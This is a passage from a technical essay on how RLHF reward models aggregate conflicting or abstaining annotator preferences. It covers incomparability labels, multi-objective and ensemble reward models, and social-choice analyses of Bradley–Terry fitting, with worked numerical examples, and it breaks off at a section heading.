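In Kurata and Nakamura's theorem, the aggregator may have a set of utility functions, but a standard reward model has only one. The form used to collect its training data usually makes annotators pick a winner even when they have no preference. Some researchers would instead let annotators answer "cannot compare" and train a model that gives each reply several scores. They treat an abstention as evidence that two of the annotator's values conflict.

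### What forced choices do to the data

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, ask what happens when someone like Carla has to choose anyway. They suppose she has two utility functions, $u_1$ and $u_2$, which disagree about options $x$ and $y$. She weights the first by $w$ and the second by $1-w$, then picks the option with the higher weighted sum. She has never settled on a weight, so $w$ varies from one occasion to the next around an average $t$.

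Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the lead of $x$ over $y$ under the two functions, and let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of $w$. If $\tau$ is small, the chance that she picks $x$ is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\frac{t\,\delta_1 + (1-t)\,\delta_2}{\tau\,|\delta_1-\delta_2|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. The same formula describes a person who has the single utility function $tu_1 + (1-t)u_2$ and makes random errors. The errors are largest on pairs where the two functions pull in opposite directions. Economists call such a person boundedly rational. Carla has made no errors, but her choices look as if she had.

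Suppose Carla's weight on Ann's function averages ½, with a standard deviation of 0.11. For the two boiler letters, $\delta_1$ is 0.4 and $\delta_2$ is −0.5, so she picks the firm letter about 31% of the time. She never picks the web search over either letter, because both functions rank it last. If all seventy abstainers in the boiler case had to choose and did so as Carla does, about 22 would pick A and 48 would pick B. Adding the thirty who prefer A makes the total 52 to 48 in favor of A, a Bradley–Terry lead of 0.08. Nobody could tell from those labels that seventy of the hundred annotators had no view.

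Benavoli and colleagues care about this because it affects whether an AI assistant will consult the person it serves. In their model, which builds on earlier work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the assistant can carry out a proposal, do nothing, or ask. It never gains by asking if it is certain of the person's utilities and believes that the person sometimes errs. The assistant would infer utilities of 0.75 for A and 0.8 for B from Carla's forced choices. It expects her to pick the "wrong" letter 31% of the time, so letting her decide is worth only about 0.785. Writing letter B is worth 0.8, so the assistant doesn't ask. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment practice is "flawed from the start".

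That conclusion is too strong. The problem about asking arises only if the assistant is certain of the person's utilities. Benavoli and colleagues show that an assistant with a single but uncertain utility function may still defer to someone who makes errors. Allowing "cannot compare" restores the case for asking only when the person makes no errors. If the person makes errors and the assistant is certain, asking is still the worse option, even with two utility functions. Repeated forced choices also reveal a trade-off that the label "cannot compare" would hide, because under the formula Carla picks $x$ more than half the time exactly when $x$ is better at her average weights.

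Some evidence outside the model supports the claim that forced choices are noisier. Drago and co-authors, whose proposal comes next, cite a 2022 experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues in which people who could defer a decision chose more consistently than people who had to decide.

### Four labels and a vector of utilities

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, work out a possible model for such labels. Their expert compares two options and gives one of four labels: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Other schemes are coarser, such as the one in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), where a single middle label covers both "approximately equal" and "unsure".

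Each option has a vector of utilities, with one number for each objective. Carla's vector for a letter would contain Ann's number and Bob's number. One option is clearly better than another only if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. This is the same rule as for utility sets, but with a short list of functions instead of a whole set.

Drago and colleagues require three things of any model that turns these vectors into labels. When one option is far ahead on every objective, the most likely label must be a clear preference. When the options don't differ on any objective, it must be "equally good". When each option is far ahead on at least one objective, it must be "cannot compare".

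Their own model extends Bradley–Terry. Let $\delta_i$ be the first option's lead on objective $i$, and $\bar\delta$ the average of these leads. Each label gets a strength:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_{\text{first}} &= \tfrac12\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i, & h_{\text{second}} &= -\tfrac12\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i,\\
h_{\text{equal}} &= \alpha, & h_{\text{cannot}} &= \gamma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2}+\beta.
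\end{aligned}
$$

The probability of a label is $e^{h}$ for that label divided by the sum of $e^{h}$ over all four labels. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how readily the expert says "equal" or "cannot compare", and $\gamma$ sets how sensitive the expert is to conflict. With one objective and without the "equal" and "cannot compare" labels, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the objectives in the boiler case are getting the repair done and staying on good terms with the landlord. With $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0$, the model gives these probabilities:

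| First letter's lead (repair, good terms) | First better | Second better | Equal | Cannot compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| (2, −2) | 5% | 5% | 8% | 82% |
| (0, 0) | 22% | 22% | 35% | 22% |
| (2, 0) | 31% | 4% | 19% | 46% |

The last row is awkward because the most likely label is "cannot compare", even though the first letter is better for the repair and no worse for the relationship. This happens because the formula measures how much the leads differ in size, not whether they have opposite signs. With two objectives, any $\gamma$ below about 0.707 avoids the problem. At 0.5, for example, "first better" gets 40% in that row and "cannot compare" gets 30%. With three objectives, $\gamma$ has to be between about 0.31 and 0.61. With four or more, no value of $\gamma$ both avoids the problem and meets the three basic requirements.

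### Why training becomes harder

The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the score lead, which means its graph never bends downward, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets their three requirements has a convex loss for all four labels.

The table shows that the loss in their own model is not convex. An expert says "cannot compare" 82% of the time when the leads are (2, −2), and equally often when they are (−2, 2). The loss on that label, which is the negative logarithm of its probability, is 0.20 in both cases. At the midpoint, (0, 0), the loss is 1.54, and a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

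To cover every possible model, the proof assumes that all four losses are convex and follows them along the line of leads $(x, -x)$:

1. Far out in either direction, "cannot compare" must be the likeliest of four labels, so its probability tends to more than ¼ and its loss levels off. A convex curve that levels off in both directions is flat. The probability of "cannot compare" is therefore the same everywhere on the line.
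2. At $x=0$ "equal" must be likelier than "cannot compare", so that constant probability is below ½.
3. The probability of "equal" must fall to zero at both ends. If it tended to a positive number at one end, convexity would make "equal" at least as likely there as at $x=0$, and it would beat "cannot compare" where it is supposed to lose.
4. At each end the two preference labels therefore share more than ½. Neither may reach the probability of "cannot compare", which is below ½, so both stay above zero. Their losses level off in both directions too, and their probabilities are constant.
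5. Three constant probabilities leave a constant remainder for "equal", and step 3 says that the remainder is zero. But "equal" has to be the likeliest label at $x=0$, which is a contradiction.

A "cannot compare" label doesn't show which option is ahead on which objective. Two mirror-image explanations therefore fit it equally well, and in practice training may settle on a poor solution between them. Drago and colleagues bound the resulting error by a sum of two terms. One shrinks as the data grow, but the other is proportional to how often the expert says "cannot compare" and does not shrink. They give an efficient way to find the true minimum for two objectives with utilities that are linear in known features, but leave the case of three or more objectives open. The result may matter little to a developer who trains a large neural network, since the loss of such a network is already non-convex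 in its parameters, even with ordinary Bradley–Terry labels.

A more practical worry is that Drago and colleagues assume the designer knows the number of objectives in advance. Finding the smallest number that explains a given set of comparisons is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. Even with the right number, the labels may not determine what each score means. With two objectives, they determine the scores except for which is which and the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores predict the same labels. Only the sum of the objectives is always recoverable, and that sum is a single score, which the model was meant to replace.

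The model also describes just one expert. If developers pooled the labels from the boiler case, 30% would be "A is better" and 70% "cannot compare", and the fitted model would describe one inconsistent person instead of a hundred people of two kinds. They could fit a separate vector for each annotator, but they would then have to combine the vectors. Drago and colleagues note a parallel between objectives and annotators, in which being better on every objective corresponds to unanimity. As a group rule, unanimity would give every annotator a veto. With ninety-nine Anns and one Bob, the two letters would be incomparable, whereas a weighted sum with equal weights would put A far ahead.

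### Ensembles that match how annotators split

Other researchers represent the whole group of annotators with several weighted reward functions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls such a collection pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the total weight of the functions that favour one reply equals the share of annotators who favour it. If 70% of annotators prefer the first reply, functions with a combined weight of 0.7 should rank it higher. A single function that sides with the majority has a squared error of $0.3^2 = 0.09$ on this pair, but two functions with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 have no error if only the function with weight 0.7 favours the first reply.

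Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for a single prompt, but an approximately calibrated one can be small. Reducing the average squared error to $\varepsilon$ takes a number of functions that grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many annotators there are. Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one model at a time. They train a reward model on the observed vote shares, find where the ensemble's shares are still wrong, train the next model on those errors, and readjust all the weights.

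They tested this on four datasets, with up to eight reward models per ensemble, all starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model:

| Dataset | Pairs | Average annotators per pair | Average share siding with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 (AI models) | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

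On held-out prompts, ensembles of only two to four models had a lower calibration error than any single function that just picks winners could achieve. The gains tapered off at around six models.

This is a real improvement over a model that always picks the majority's choice, but the comparison favours ensembles more than it seems to. A Bradley–Terry model can also represent a 70–30 split, by scoring one response 0.85 higher than the other. The split disappears later, when developers train a language model to maximise the score. The experiment also doesn't test abstention, because Halpern and colleagues removed the ties from MultiPref before training. Treating the boiler case the same way would leave only thirty votes, all for A, and every function in a calibrated ensemble would rank A first. An ensemble like this can represent disagreement between annotators who choose, but it needs an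 added "cannot compare" label to represent doubt.

The functions in the ensemble also don't correspond to real groups of people. Without annotator identities, infinitely many populations could have produced the same vote shares. *MoPLEx* (2026), which tries to recover the groups, finds that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models does no better than random guessing when there are more than two. Longer rankings solve the problem in its synthetic experiments, but with $k$ groups each ranking has to contain more than $2k$ replies, so annotators would have to rank at least seven replies at a time for three groups.

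A different approach uses records of who made each comparison. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) fits a few basic reward functions shared by all annotators and a set of weights for each annotator, so each person's reward is their own mixture of the same functions. These personal models then serve as potential members of a jury.

*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) treats every recorded preference as a separate test, without using annotators' identities. Its algorithm starts with random candidate reward functions and puts the preferences in a random order. It applies each test in turn and drops the candidates that fail, unless all of them fail. The survivor enters the next pool, and the process repeats with new orders and small random changes to the candidates. When two preferences conflict, the earlier one in the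 order takes priority, so different orders favour functions that suit different groups.

Another option is to have one model output a distribution of scores for each reply. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) predicts a mean and a standard deviation and adds labels for individual replies to the usual comparisons. In simulations, two such labels made both estimates more accurate. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows distributions with several peaks and finds them more often on replies that human raters disagreed about more.

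Separate distributions don't record which annotators like which letter. Suppose half the annotators love letter A and hate B, and the other half feel the reverse. Each letter's distribution then has one peak at the top of the scale and one at the bottom, but the same would be true if half the annotators loved both letters and the rest hated both. Offering both letters would please everyone in the first case and only half the annotators in the second. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues consider this loss of information harmless when a system judges the risk of a single reply, but not when it must compare whole sequences of actions.

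### How a system can act on several scores

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) advises developers to record which annotators disagree with each other, about which items, and how confident they are, before deciding how the system should handle the disagreement. They do eventually have to decide, because the tenant still needs a letter from the system.

One cautious rule is to maximise the worst case. In the earlier example with thirty Anns and seventy Carlas, the total for A ranged from 65 to 100 and the total for B from 60 to 88, depending on how the seventy see the letters, so A has the better worst case. A lottery that sends A 44% of the time and B the rest does better still, guaranteeing an expected total of about 78. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues suggest a similar use for their set of policies, to limit risk across groups so that no group is left out of the calculation.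 But worst-case rules depend heavily on how the designer scales the utilities. If we halve all of Bob's numbers, which changes none of his preferences, the worst totals become 47.5 for A and 53 for B, and B wins.

Another approach is to keep every policy that no other policy beats on all scores. Under Ann's and Bob's scoring functions, this rules out the web search but leaves both letters and every lottery between them. No single policy is best, so somebody still has to choose. The system could show the tenant both letters or, as Halpern and colleagues also suggest, merge them into one consensus reply.

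Drago and colleagues still use weighted sums of the learned objectives, maximising them under many different weights to find undominated policies. Any policy that maximises a sum with positive weights is undominated, so using an ordinary single-score model amounts to choosing one of these policies in advance. Much of the dispute is then about who should set the weights, and whether they should do so before training or after seeing the options.

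With personalisation, the system selects the policy that best fits what each user has said or done, so a tenant who wants a fight gets the firm letter. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small partly because they worry that too much tailoring would create echo chambers. They also describe a version that instead draws a policy at random according to the ensemble's weights. Over many requests this preserves variety, although a particular tenant may get a letter they would not have chosen.

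Finally, the system can ask a question such as "Do you want to sound firm or friendly?", which would settle the boiler case in seconds. Benavoli and colleagues' argument supports this response. In their model, though, the status quo stands whenever the person does not find the proposal better, and a tenant with no letter has no useful status quo. Questions also take up the user's time. When Benavoli and colleagues add a penalty for each message in the version with a single utility function, an assistant that is certain of the person's utilities never asks, even if the person makes no errors.

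## The voting-theory objection to pooled comparisons

Whether a system has one score or several, somebody has to weigh people's preferences against each other at some stage. Researchers from voting theory argue that the standard pipeline already does this, even if nobody intended it. They treat each label as a vote for one answer over another, and the Bradley–Terry loss as the rule that combines the votes into scores. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues that developers should use social choice theory, the field that studies such rules, when people's feedback conflicts.

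Voting theorists usually write down a property that any acceptable rule should have, then check whether a rule has it for every possible set of votes. This test differs from Harsanyi's because a voting rule only has to treat the recorded votes properly, while a weighted sum combines people's utilities, which nobody observes. A voting theorist therefore never has to compare Ann's utilities with Bob's. The drawback is that votes don't show how much people care.

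### Reward training as an election

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, define a reward model as a voting rule that scores every possible answer by how good the population thinks it is. They also describe how this differs from an ordinary election. An election has a fixed list of candidates, and theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. In RLHF, annotators may not represent the population, each sees only a few answers, and nobody controls which annotator judges which pair. The reward model must also score answers that no annotator has seen.

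A reward model has to generalise from the answers people judged to new ones and combine the judgments of people who disagree. According to Dai and Fleisig, RLHF research has concentrated almost entirely on generalisation, which is reasonable only if annotators don't disagree in any meaningful way.

Some familiar requirements on voting rules make little sense for reward models. One is that an answer which most voters rank first should win, but a reward model doesn't pick a winner. Two other requirements do apply. Pareto, which in these papers concerns strict preferences between single answers, requires A to score higher than B if every voter prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority's choices on all pairs form a single ranking, the scores follow it.

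### Why Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the standard method ranks answers by their Borda count. In a Borda election with three candidates, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last. A candidate's total is the number of head-to-head comparisons it wins across all voters and rivals.

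The reason is visible in the equations for the fit. Let $w_{ij}$ be the number of labels that favour answer $i$ over answer $j$, and $n_{ij}$ the number of labels on that pair. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero gives one equation for each answer:

$$\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij} = \sum_{j\neq i} n_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

The left side is the number of comparisons that answer $i$ won, and the right side is the expected number under the model. Suppose every pair has the same number of labels, $n$. If we add $n/2$ to both sides, as if each answer tied with itself, the right side becomes $n\sum_j \sigma(r_i-r_j)$, summed over all answers. This is the same increasing function of $r_i$ for every answer, so an answer with more wins has a higher score.

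Siththaranjan and colleagues assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any score to any answer. They also add a small penalty on large scores, which ensures that a best fit always exists and does not affect the order of the answers.

The Borda count can overrule a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Three of the five like blue best, but with two points for each first place and one for each second, red wins by 7 points to 6. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives red a 58% chance of beating blue, although 60% of the voters prefer blue to red.

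Red wins only because green is on the ballot. Without green, blue beats red three votes to two. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this kind of sensitivity, where adding an option similar to an existing one can change the winner, among the faults that RLHF inherits from Borda. Annotators can also gain by lying. If the three blue voters pretend to like red least, red drops to 4 points, green rises to 5, and blue wins with 6. Dai and Fleisig think strategic voting is a less pressing problem for reward models because there are so many possible answers.

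A Borda count, like a weighted sum of utilities, is a sum over people, but it adds up how each person ranks an answer relative to the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues express it as an average percentile, meaning the share of answers that each annotator places below the given answer, averaged over annotators. An answer that would seriously harm an annotator therefore gets the same bottom score from them as one that is merely their least favourite. This is why a minority with a lot at stake can lose, as in their example of a college-admissions chatbot that stops mentioning grants for low-income students because most of its users have high incomes.

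The difference from Harsanyi's rule does not depend on disagreement. Suppose a hundred annotators are all exactly like Ann, with utilities of 1 for the firm letter, 0.6 for the conciliatory letter and 0 for the web search, and that they always choose the answer they prefer. Every weighted sum puts the conciliatory letter six tenths of the way up from the web search to the firm letter. But the labels only reveal the order, and with equal numbers of labels on each pair the penalised fit is symmetric, so it puts the conciliatory letter exactly halfway. That is the rival score from the earlier example, the one that preferred a 55–45 lottery to the conciliatory letter when Ann and Bob both preferred the letter. The method can go against a hundred identical people as soon as there is a lottery to rank. (Whether better data could recover people's average utilities is a separate problem, which comes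 up later.)

Pooling also affects reward models trained on real data. In Anthropic's HH dataset, annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained separate reward models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels, and both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful reply to a safe one 52% of the time, the harmlessness model did so 4% of the time, and the combined model did so 25% of the time, a compromise that nobody had chosen.

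The match with Borda depends on equal numbers of labels for each pair, and annotators who skip pairs make those numbers unequal. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) repeats the proof for rankings of chatbots and warns that the result may fail if some pairs have more votes than others. If some pairs have no votes, it is no longer clear what the Borda ranking is, according to *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024), and Bradley–Terry may rank answers differently.

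### Unanimity when any score is possible

When voters give complete rankings and all of them rank A above B, the Borda count also ranks A above B, because A gets more points than B from each voter. Annotators don't give complete rankings, so this argument doesn't apply to their comparisons.

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied what happens without them. One of their motivating cases was a project on kidney exchange, which asked online workers which of two patients should receive a kidney and fitted a single Bradley–Terry model to the pooled replies. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted to know which guarantees survive such pooling. Their Pareto condition says that A must score at least as high as B if two things hold in the pooled counts:

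- A beats B more often than B beats A.
- For every other answer $x$, A beats $x$ more times than B does, and $x$ beats A fewer times than it beats B.

They prove that Bradley–Terry fitting and many related models always satisfy this. If the fit put B above A, swapping the two scores would make the observed labels more probable, so that fit could not have been the best one.

The condition doesn't depend on pairs that involve neither A nor B, so those comparisons can all be missing. But A has to beat every other answer at least once and B has to lose to every other answer at least once, so each must have been compared with all the others. No individual annotator has to judge every pair, because the counts are pooled. The condition also uses counts rather than percentages, so if A has been compared with an answer far less often than B has, A can fail the condition while winning a larger share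 of its comparisons.

Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, with this method, an extra label for A over B never lowers A's score or raises B's relative to any other answer.

Bradley–Terry is worse at preserving majority rankings. Suppose A beats both B and C by 3 labels to 2, while B beats C by 10 to 1. The majority's ranking is A, B, C, but the fitted Bradley–Terry scores are 0 for A, 0.32 for B and −1.26 for C. B's lopsided win over C lifts it above A. When Noothigattu and colleagues drew three-answer datasets at random from those with a consistent majority ranking, Bradley–Terry departed from that ranking in 16.6% of them.

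### Unanimity when the model limits the scores

Real reward models cannot give every answer the score that would fit best. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied a simple version of this limit, in which the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, as when developers freeze a language model's weights and train one layer on top. They proved that fitting such a score with the Bradley–Terry loss, or almost any other convex loss, can reverse a unanimous preference, even when every voter ranks every answer.

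The counterexample starts with three answers that have two features each: $a$ at (2, 1), $b$ at (1, 1) and $c$ at (0, 0). More than half the voters rank them $a$, $b$, $c$, and the rest rank them in reverse. Each pair then has the same split of votes, so the best fit places $b$ halfway between $a$ and $c$. This requires putting all the weight on the first feature.

Each answer now gets a near-copy. The copy of $c$ has very slightly less of the first feature and very slightly more of the second. The majority cares mostly about the second feature, so it prefers the copy to $c$. The minority dislikes the first feature, so it prefers the copy too. If the copies are close enough to the originals, they barely change the fit, which still rewards the first feature and gives the second almost no weight. The copy of $c$ therefore scores below $c$, even though every voter prefers it.

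Making the model more complex does not guarantee Pareto. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that Pareto can still fail if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. Three voters and two features are enough for this failure. The number of answers in their construction grows with the capacity of the model, and is $d(d+1)+2$ for polynomials of degree $d$.

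In the paper's smallest example, which has one voter and three answers, the fitted model ranks two of the answers in the wrong order. Suppose the answers are $a$ at (1, 0), $b$ at (0, 0) and $c$ at (−0.1, 0.1). The voter's weights on the two features are 0.5 and 1, so the voter values $a$ at 0.5, $c$ at 0.05 and $b$ at 0. Suppose also that the fitted weight vector must have length 1. Putting most of the weight on the first feature separates $a$ clearly from both $b$ and $c$, which reduces the loss on two comparisons. Ranking $c$ above $b$ reduces the loss by very little, because those answers are almost the same. The best weights are roughly 0.998 and 0.055, which give $c$ a score of about −0.09, below $b$'s score of 0.

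With a single voter and no limit on the size of the weights, the model could scale up the voter's own weights and get every comparison right. When voters disagree about a pair, a large gap between its two scores fits the votes on the other side badly. Disagreement on some pairs therefore discourages large scores, and can lead the model to get a pair wrong even when everybody agrees on it.

Hollender and Kraiczy also found conditions under which linear scores do satisfy Pareto. Each comparison can be represented as an arrow from one answer's features to the other's. If the arrows cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, and at least two voters have different priorities, the fitted score respects every unanimous preference, including those about answers that are not in the data. The proof shows that a score violating a unanimous preference cannot be the best fit, because turning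 its weights towards the direction that everybody likes, without changing their length, would reduce the loss for every voter. The guarantee can fail if the lengths vary, even when the arrows cover all directions evenly. Developers can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but evening out the directions may require new comparisons. Majority consistency can fail even when all these conditions hold, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable there, because with two groups of voters it makes the score jump from one group's priorities to the other's as the split passes 50%.

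These are all existence proofs, so they don't tell us how often real reward models reverse unanimous preferences. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, published in October, provide some numbers. They start from the fact that a linear score cannot produce most rankings. Three answers with a single feature, at 0, 1 and 2, can only come out in that order or in reverse. So they give each answer a personal correction, which they call slack:

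$$r(c) = \theta\cdot x_c + \varepsilon_c.$$

Here $x_c$ is the list of the answer's features, $\theta$ the list of weights and $\varepsilon_c$ the slack. A linear program finds the smallest total slack for which the scores respect every unanimous preference and every majority preference, after dropping some majority preferences if they form a cycle. New answers have no computed slack, so a second version of the program also adds a penalty for each comparison that the linear part gets wrong without slack, and developers keep only the linear part.

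Nasipuri and colleagues tested this on data from an experiment in machine-assisted deliberation, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial pooled 500 of these small elections. The table gives the share of preferences that each linear score reversed, with the slack removed:

| Method | Unanimous preferences | Other majority preferences | All |
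|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Second slack program | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The 16.12% reduction that Nasipuri and colleagues report is the percentage-point difference between the totals, 17.51% and 1.39%. Most of it comes from majority preferences; reversals of unanimous preferences were already rare. The comparison also favours the new method, since they score both methods on the preferences that the program was built to satisfy. How well each method does on unseen answers matters more for a reward model.

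A larger model would fit the unanimous pairs better but run into another problem. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, consider three answers where two thirds of the pooled votes favour the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first. A crude model that cannot distinguish two of the answers gives them the same score. A finer model can distinguish all three, but no scores fit the votes, because each answer would have to outscore the next in the cycle by $\log 2$, or about 0.69, and the differences around a cycle must add up to zero. Dong and colleagues prove that a finer representation loses less information but tends to reveal more of these cycles.

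### How an abstention switches Pareto off

Ge and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy, and Nasipuri and colleagues all define the Pareto condition in terms of every voter. Ge and colleagues assume complete rankings and apply the condition when the share of voters who prefer A to B is 1. Nasipuri and colleagues use the same share, calculated over all voters. Hollender and Kraiczy allow partial data, but apply the condition only to comparisons that appear in every voter's list.

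The condition therefore stops applying if even one annotator abstains, as in the earlier case of ninety-nine Anns and one Carla. The majority condition still applies in that case. It doesn't apply to the boiler letters, because the thirty annotators with a preference are not a majority of the hundred, so neither condition restricts how a rule ranks those two letters.

In a typical preference dataset, no pair has a label from every annotator, so any set of scores satisfies Pareto in this form. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that developers will only collect a few comparisons per person. They reply that this strengthens their negative results, since Bradley–Terry fails even with complete rankings, and that developers could estimate unanimity from a sample. Hollender and Kraiczy avoid the problem by treating written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. There are few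 of these principles, and each could be applied to every pair.

An obvious repair is to require unanimity only among those who judged the pair. If we treat everyone else as unable to compare the two answers, Pareto\* requires the same thing for single answers whenever somebody has a strict preference between them. Noothigattu and colleagues considered almost the same condition and rejected it. In their example, A beats B a hundred times, B beats C once and C beats A once, with no votes the other way. The condition would force all three scores to be equal, but they think A should clearly score higher than B. Unopposed preferences that form a cycle are a problem for any single score, as the next section discusses. But Bradley–Terry fitting can violate the repaired condition even without such a cycle.

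### Twenty-one annotators

The following example follows from the equations for the fit, though none of these papers contains it. A new prompt has three answers, A, B and C, and 21 annotators each judge a single pair. Ten compare A with C, and nine of them choose C. Ten compare B with C, and nine of them choose B. The last annotator compares A with B and chooses A.

Setting C's score to 0, the three equations are

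$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & 10\,\sigma(r_A) + \sigma(r_A-r_B) = 2,\\
\text{B:}\quad & 10\,\sigma(r_B) + \sigma(r_B-r_A) = 9,\\
\text{C:}\quad & 10\,\sigma(-r_A) + 10\,\sigma(-r_B) = 10.
\end{aligned}
$$

The equation for C holds only if $r_A = -r_B$. Writing $s$ for $r_B$, the equation for B becomes

$$10\,\sigma(s) + \sigma(2s) = 9.$$

With $x = e^s$ this is the cubic $2x^3 - 8x^2 + x - 9 = 0$, whose only real solution is about 4.14. So $s$ is about 1.42, and the scores are −1.42 for A, 0 for C and 1.42 for B.

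| Pair | Labels | Fitted chance |
|---|---|---|
| C against A | 9 to 1 for C | 81% for C |
| B against C | 9 to 1 for B | 81% for B |
| A against B | 1 to 0 for A | 94.5% for B |

The model gives B a probability close to 1 of beating A, although the only person who compared them chose A. Limited training or model capacity doesn't cause this result. Any answer can be reached from any other through a chain of wins, and Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the best fit is then finite and unique. Their Pareto condition doesn't prevent the result, because it applies only if A beats C more times than B does, and A beat C once while B beat C nine times.

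If we read the silence of the other twenty as incomparability, nobody holds B to be at least as good as A. Pareto\* then requires the aggregator not to rank B as high as A. A single score can comply easily. Annotators disagree about both pairs that include C, so Pareto\* leaves those open, and any score that puts A above B will do. (This concerns single answers only. The annotators' views about lotteries could add further requirements.)

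The lone annotator's label did lower B's fitted chance of beating A, which would otherwise have been 98.8%. But it would take eight annotators, all choosing A over B, to bring the two answers level. If this pair had ten labels, as the other pairs do, and all ten favored A, then A would have 11 wins, C 10 and B 9, and the Borda result would put A first. So the order of A and B depends on how many people the developers ask to compare them, even if everyone makes the same choice.

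*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same point about majority cycles, where the reward RLHF learns depends on which comparisons happen to be in the dataset.

### Whether indirect evidence should count

A defender of Bradley–Terry will say that the other twenty annotators gave indirect evidence about A and B. Most people who compared C with A preferred C, and most who compared B with C preferred B. One vote for A over B is weak evidence against all that. Making the score agree with that vote would also worsen the fit. Among scores that do not put B above A, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, which assigns every label a probability of one half. The average loss per label would rise from 0.48 to 0.69.

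This is a good reply if every annotator has a complete ranking in mind and the developers assigned pairs at random. Suppose that 90% of the population really prefers C to A and 90% prefers B to C. Since at most 10% lack each preference, at least 80% hold both and therefore prefer B to A. The lone annotator who prefers A to B then belongs to a minority of at most 20%, and it would be odd to let that person decide.

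The inference weakens quickly as the majorities shrink. If both are 75%, it guarantees only that at least half the population prefers B to A. Suppose both are two thirds, and nobody has compared A with B. Bradley–Terry then gives B an 80% chance of beating A. But the population could consist of three equal groups with the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, in which case two thirds of people prefer A to B. The same data could also come from a population in which 80% of people do prefer B to A.

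A fitted ranking can contradict the direct comparisons between two options even when there are a fair number of them. In another example from Noothigattu and colleagues, A beats C by 12 labels to 8, C beats B by 100 to 1, and B beats A by 100 to 1. The fit ranks C above A, which they call "perfectly sensible". That seems too generous. The fitted scores of their model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry, imply that C should beat A about 98% of the time, but C won only 40% of their twenty comparisons. Such a large gap suggests that the people who compared A with C were not like the others, or that there is no common ranking to find.

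The reply fails completely if the twenty annotators in the earlier example saw all three pairs and declined to judge two of them. Nine people would then prefer C to A without being able to place B, and nine others would prefer B to C without being able to place A. The 80% came from people who hold both preferences. Here nobody does, so nobody's views imply that B is better than A. The model would combine one person's preference with another's to reach a conclusion that none of the 21 accepts. Yet the developers would have recorded the same 21 labels, so the fit would be the same.

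## Why one score usually cannot respect every abstention

In the example with twenty-one annotators, any single score that put A above B satisfied Pareto\*, but that example left out lotteries. Satisfying Pareto\* is much harder in general, because the score has to be a weighted sum of every selection at once. Kurata and Nakamura do not work out this case, so the arguments about single scores below are deductions from their theorem and axioms.

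### Pairs that nobody can rank

A hundred Carlas cannot rank the two boiler letters, so Pareto\* makes the aggregator abstain too.

A single score can't represent an abstention between letters A and B. It either ranks one higher or gives both the same number, and a tie makes each at least as good as the other. The same is true of lotteries, so if there are two lotteries that every annotator finds incomparable, no single score satisfies Pareto\*.

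### A cycle of preferences that nobody opposes

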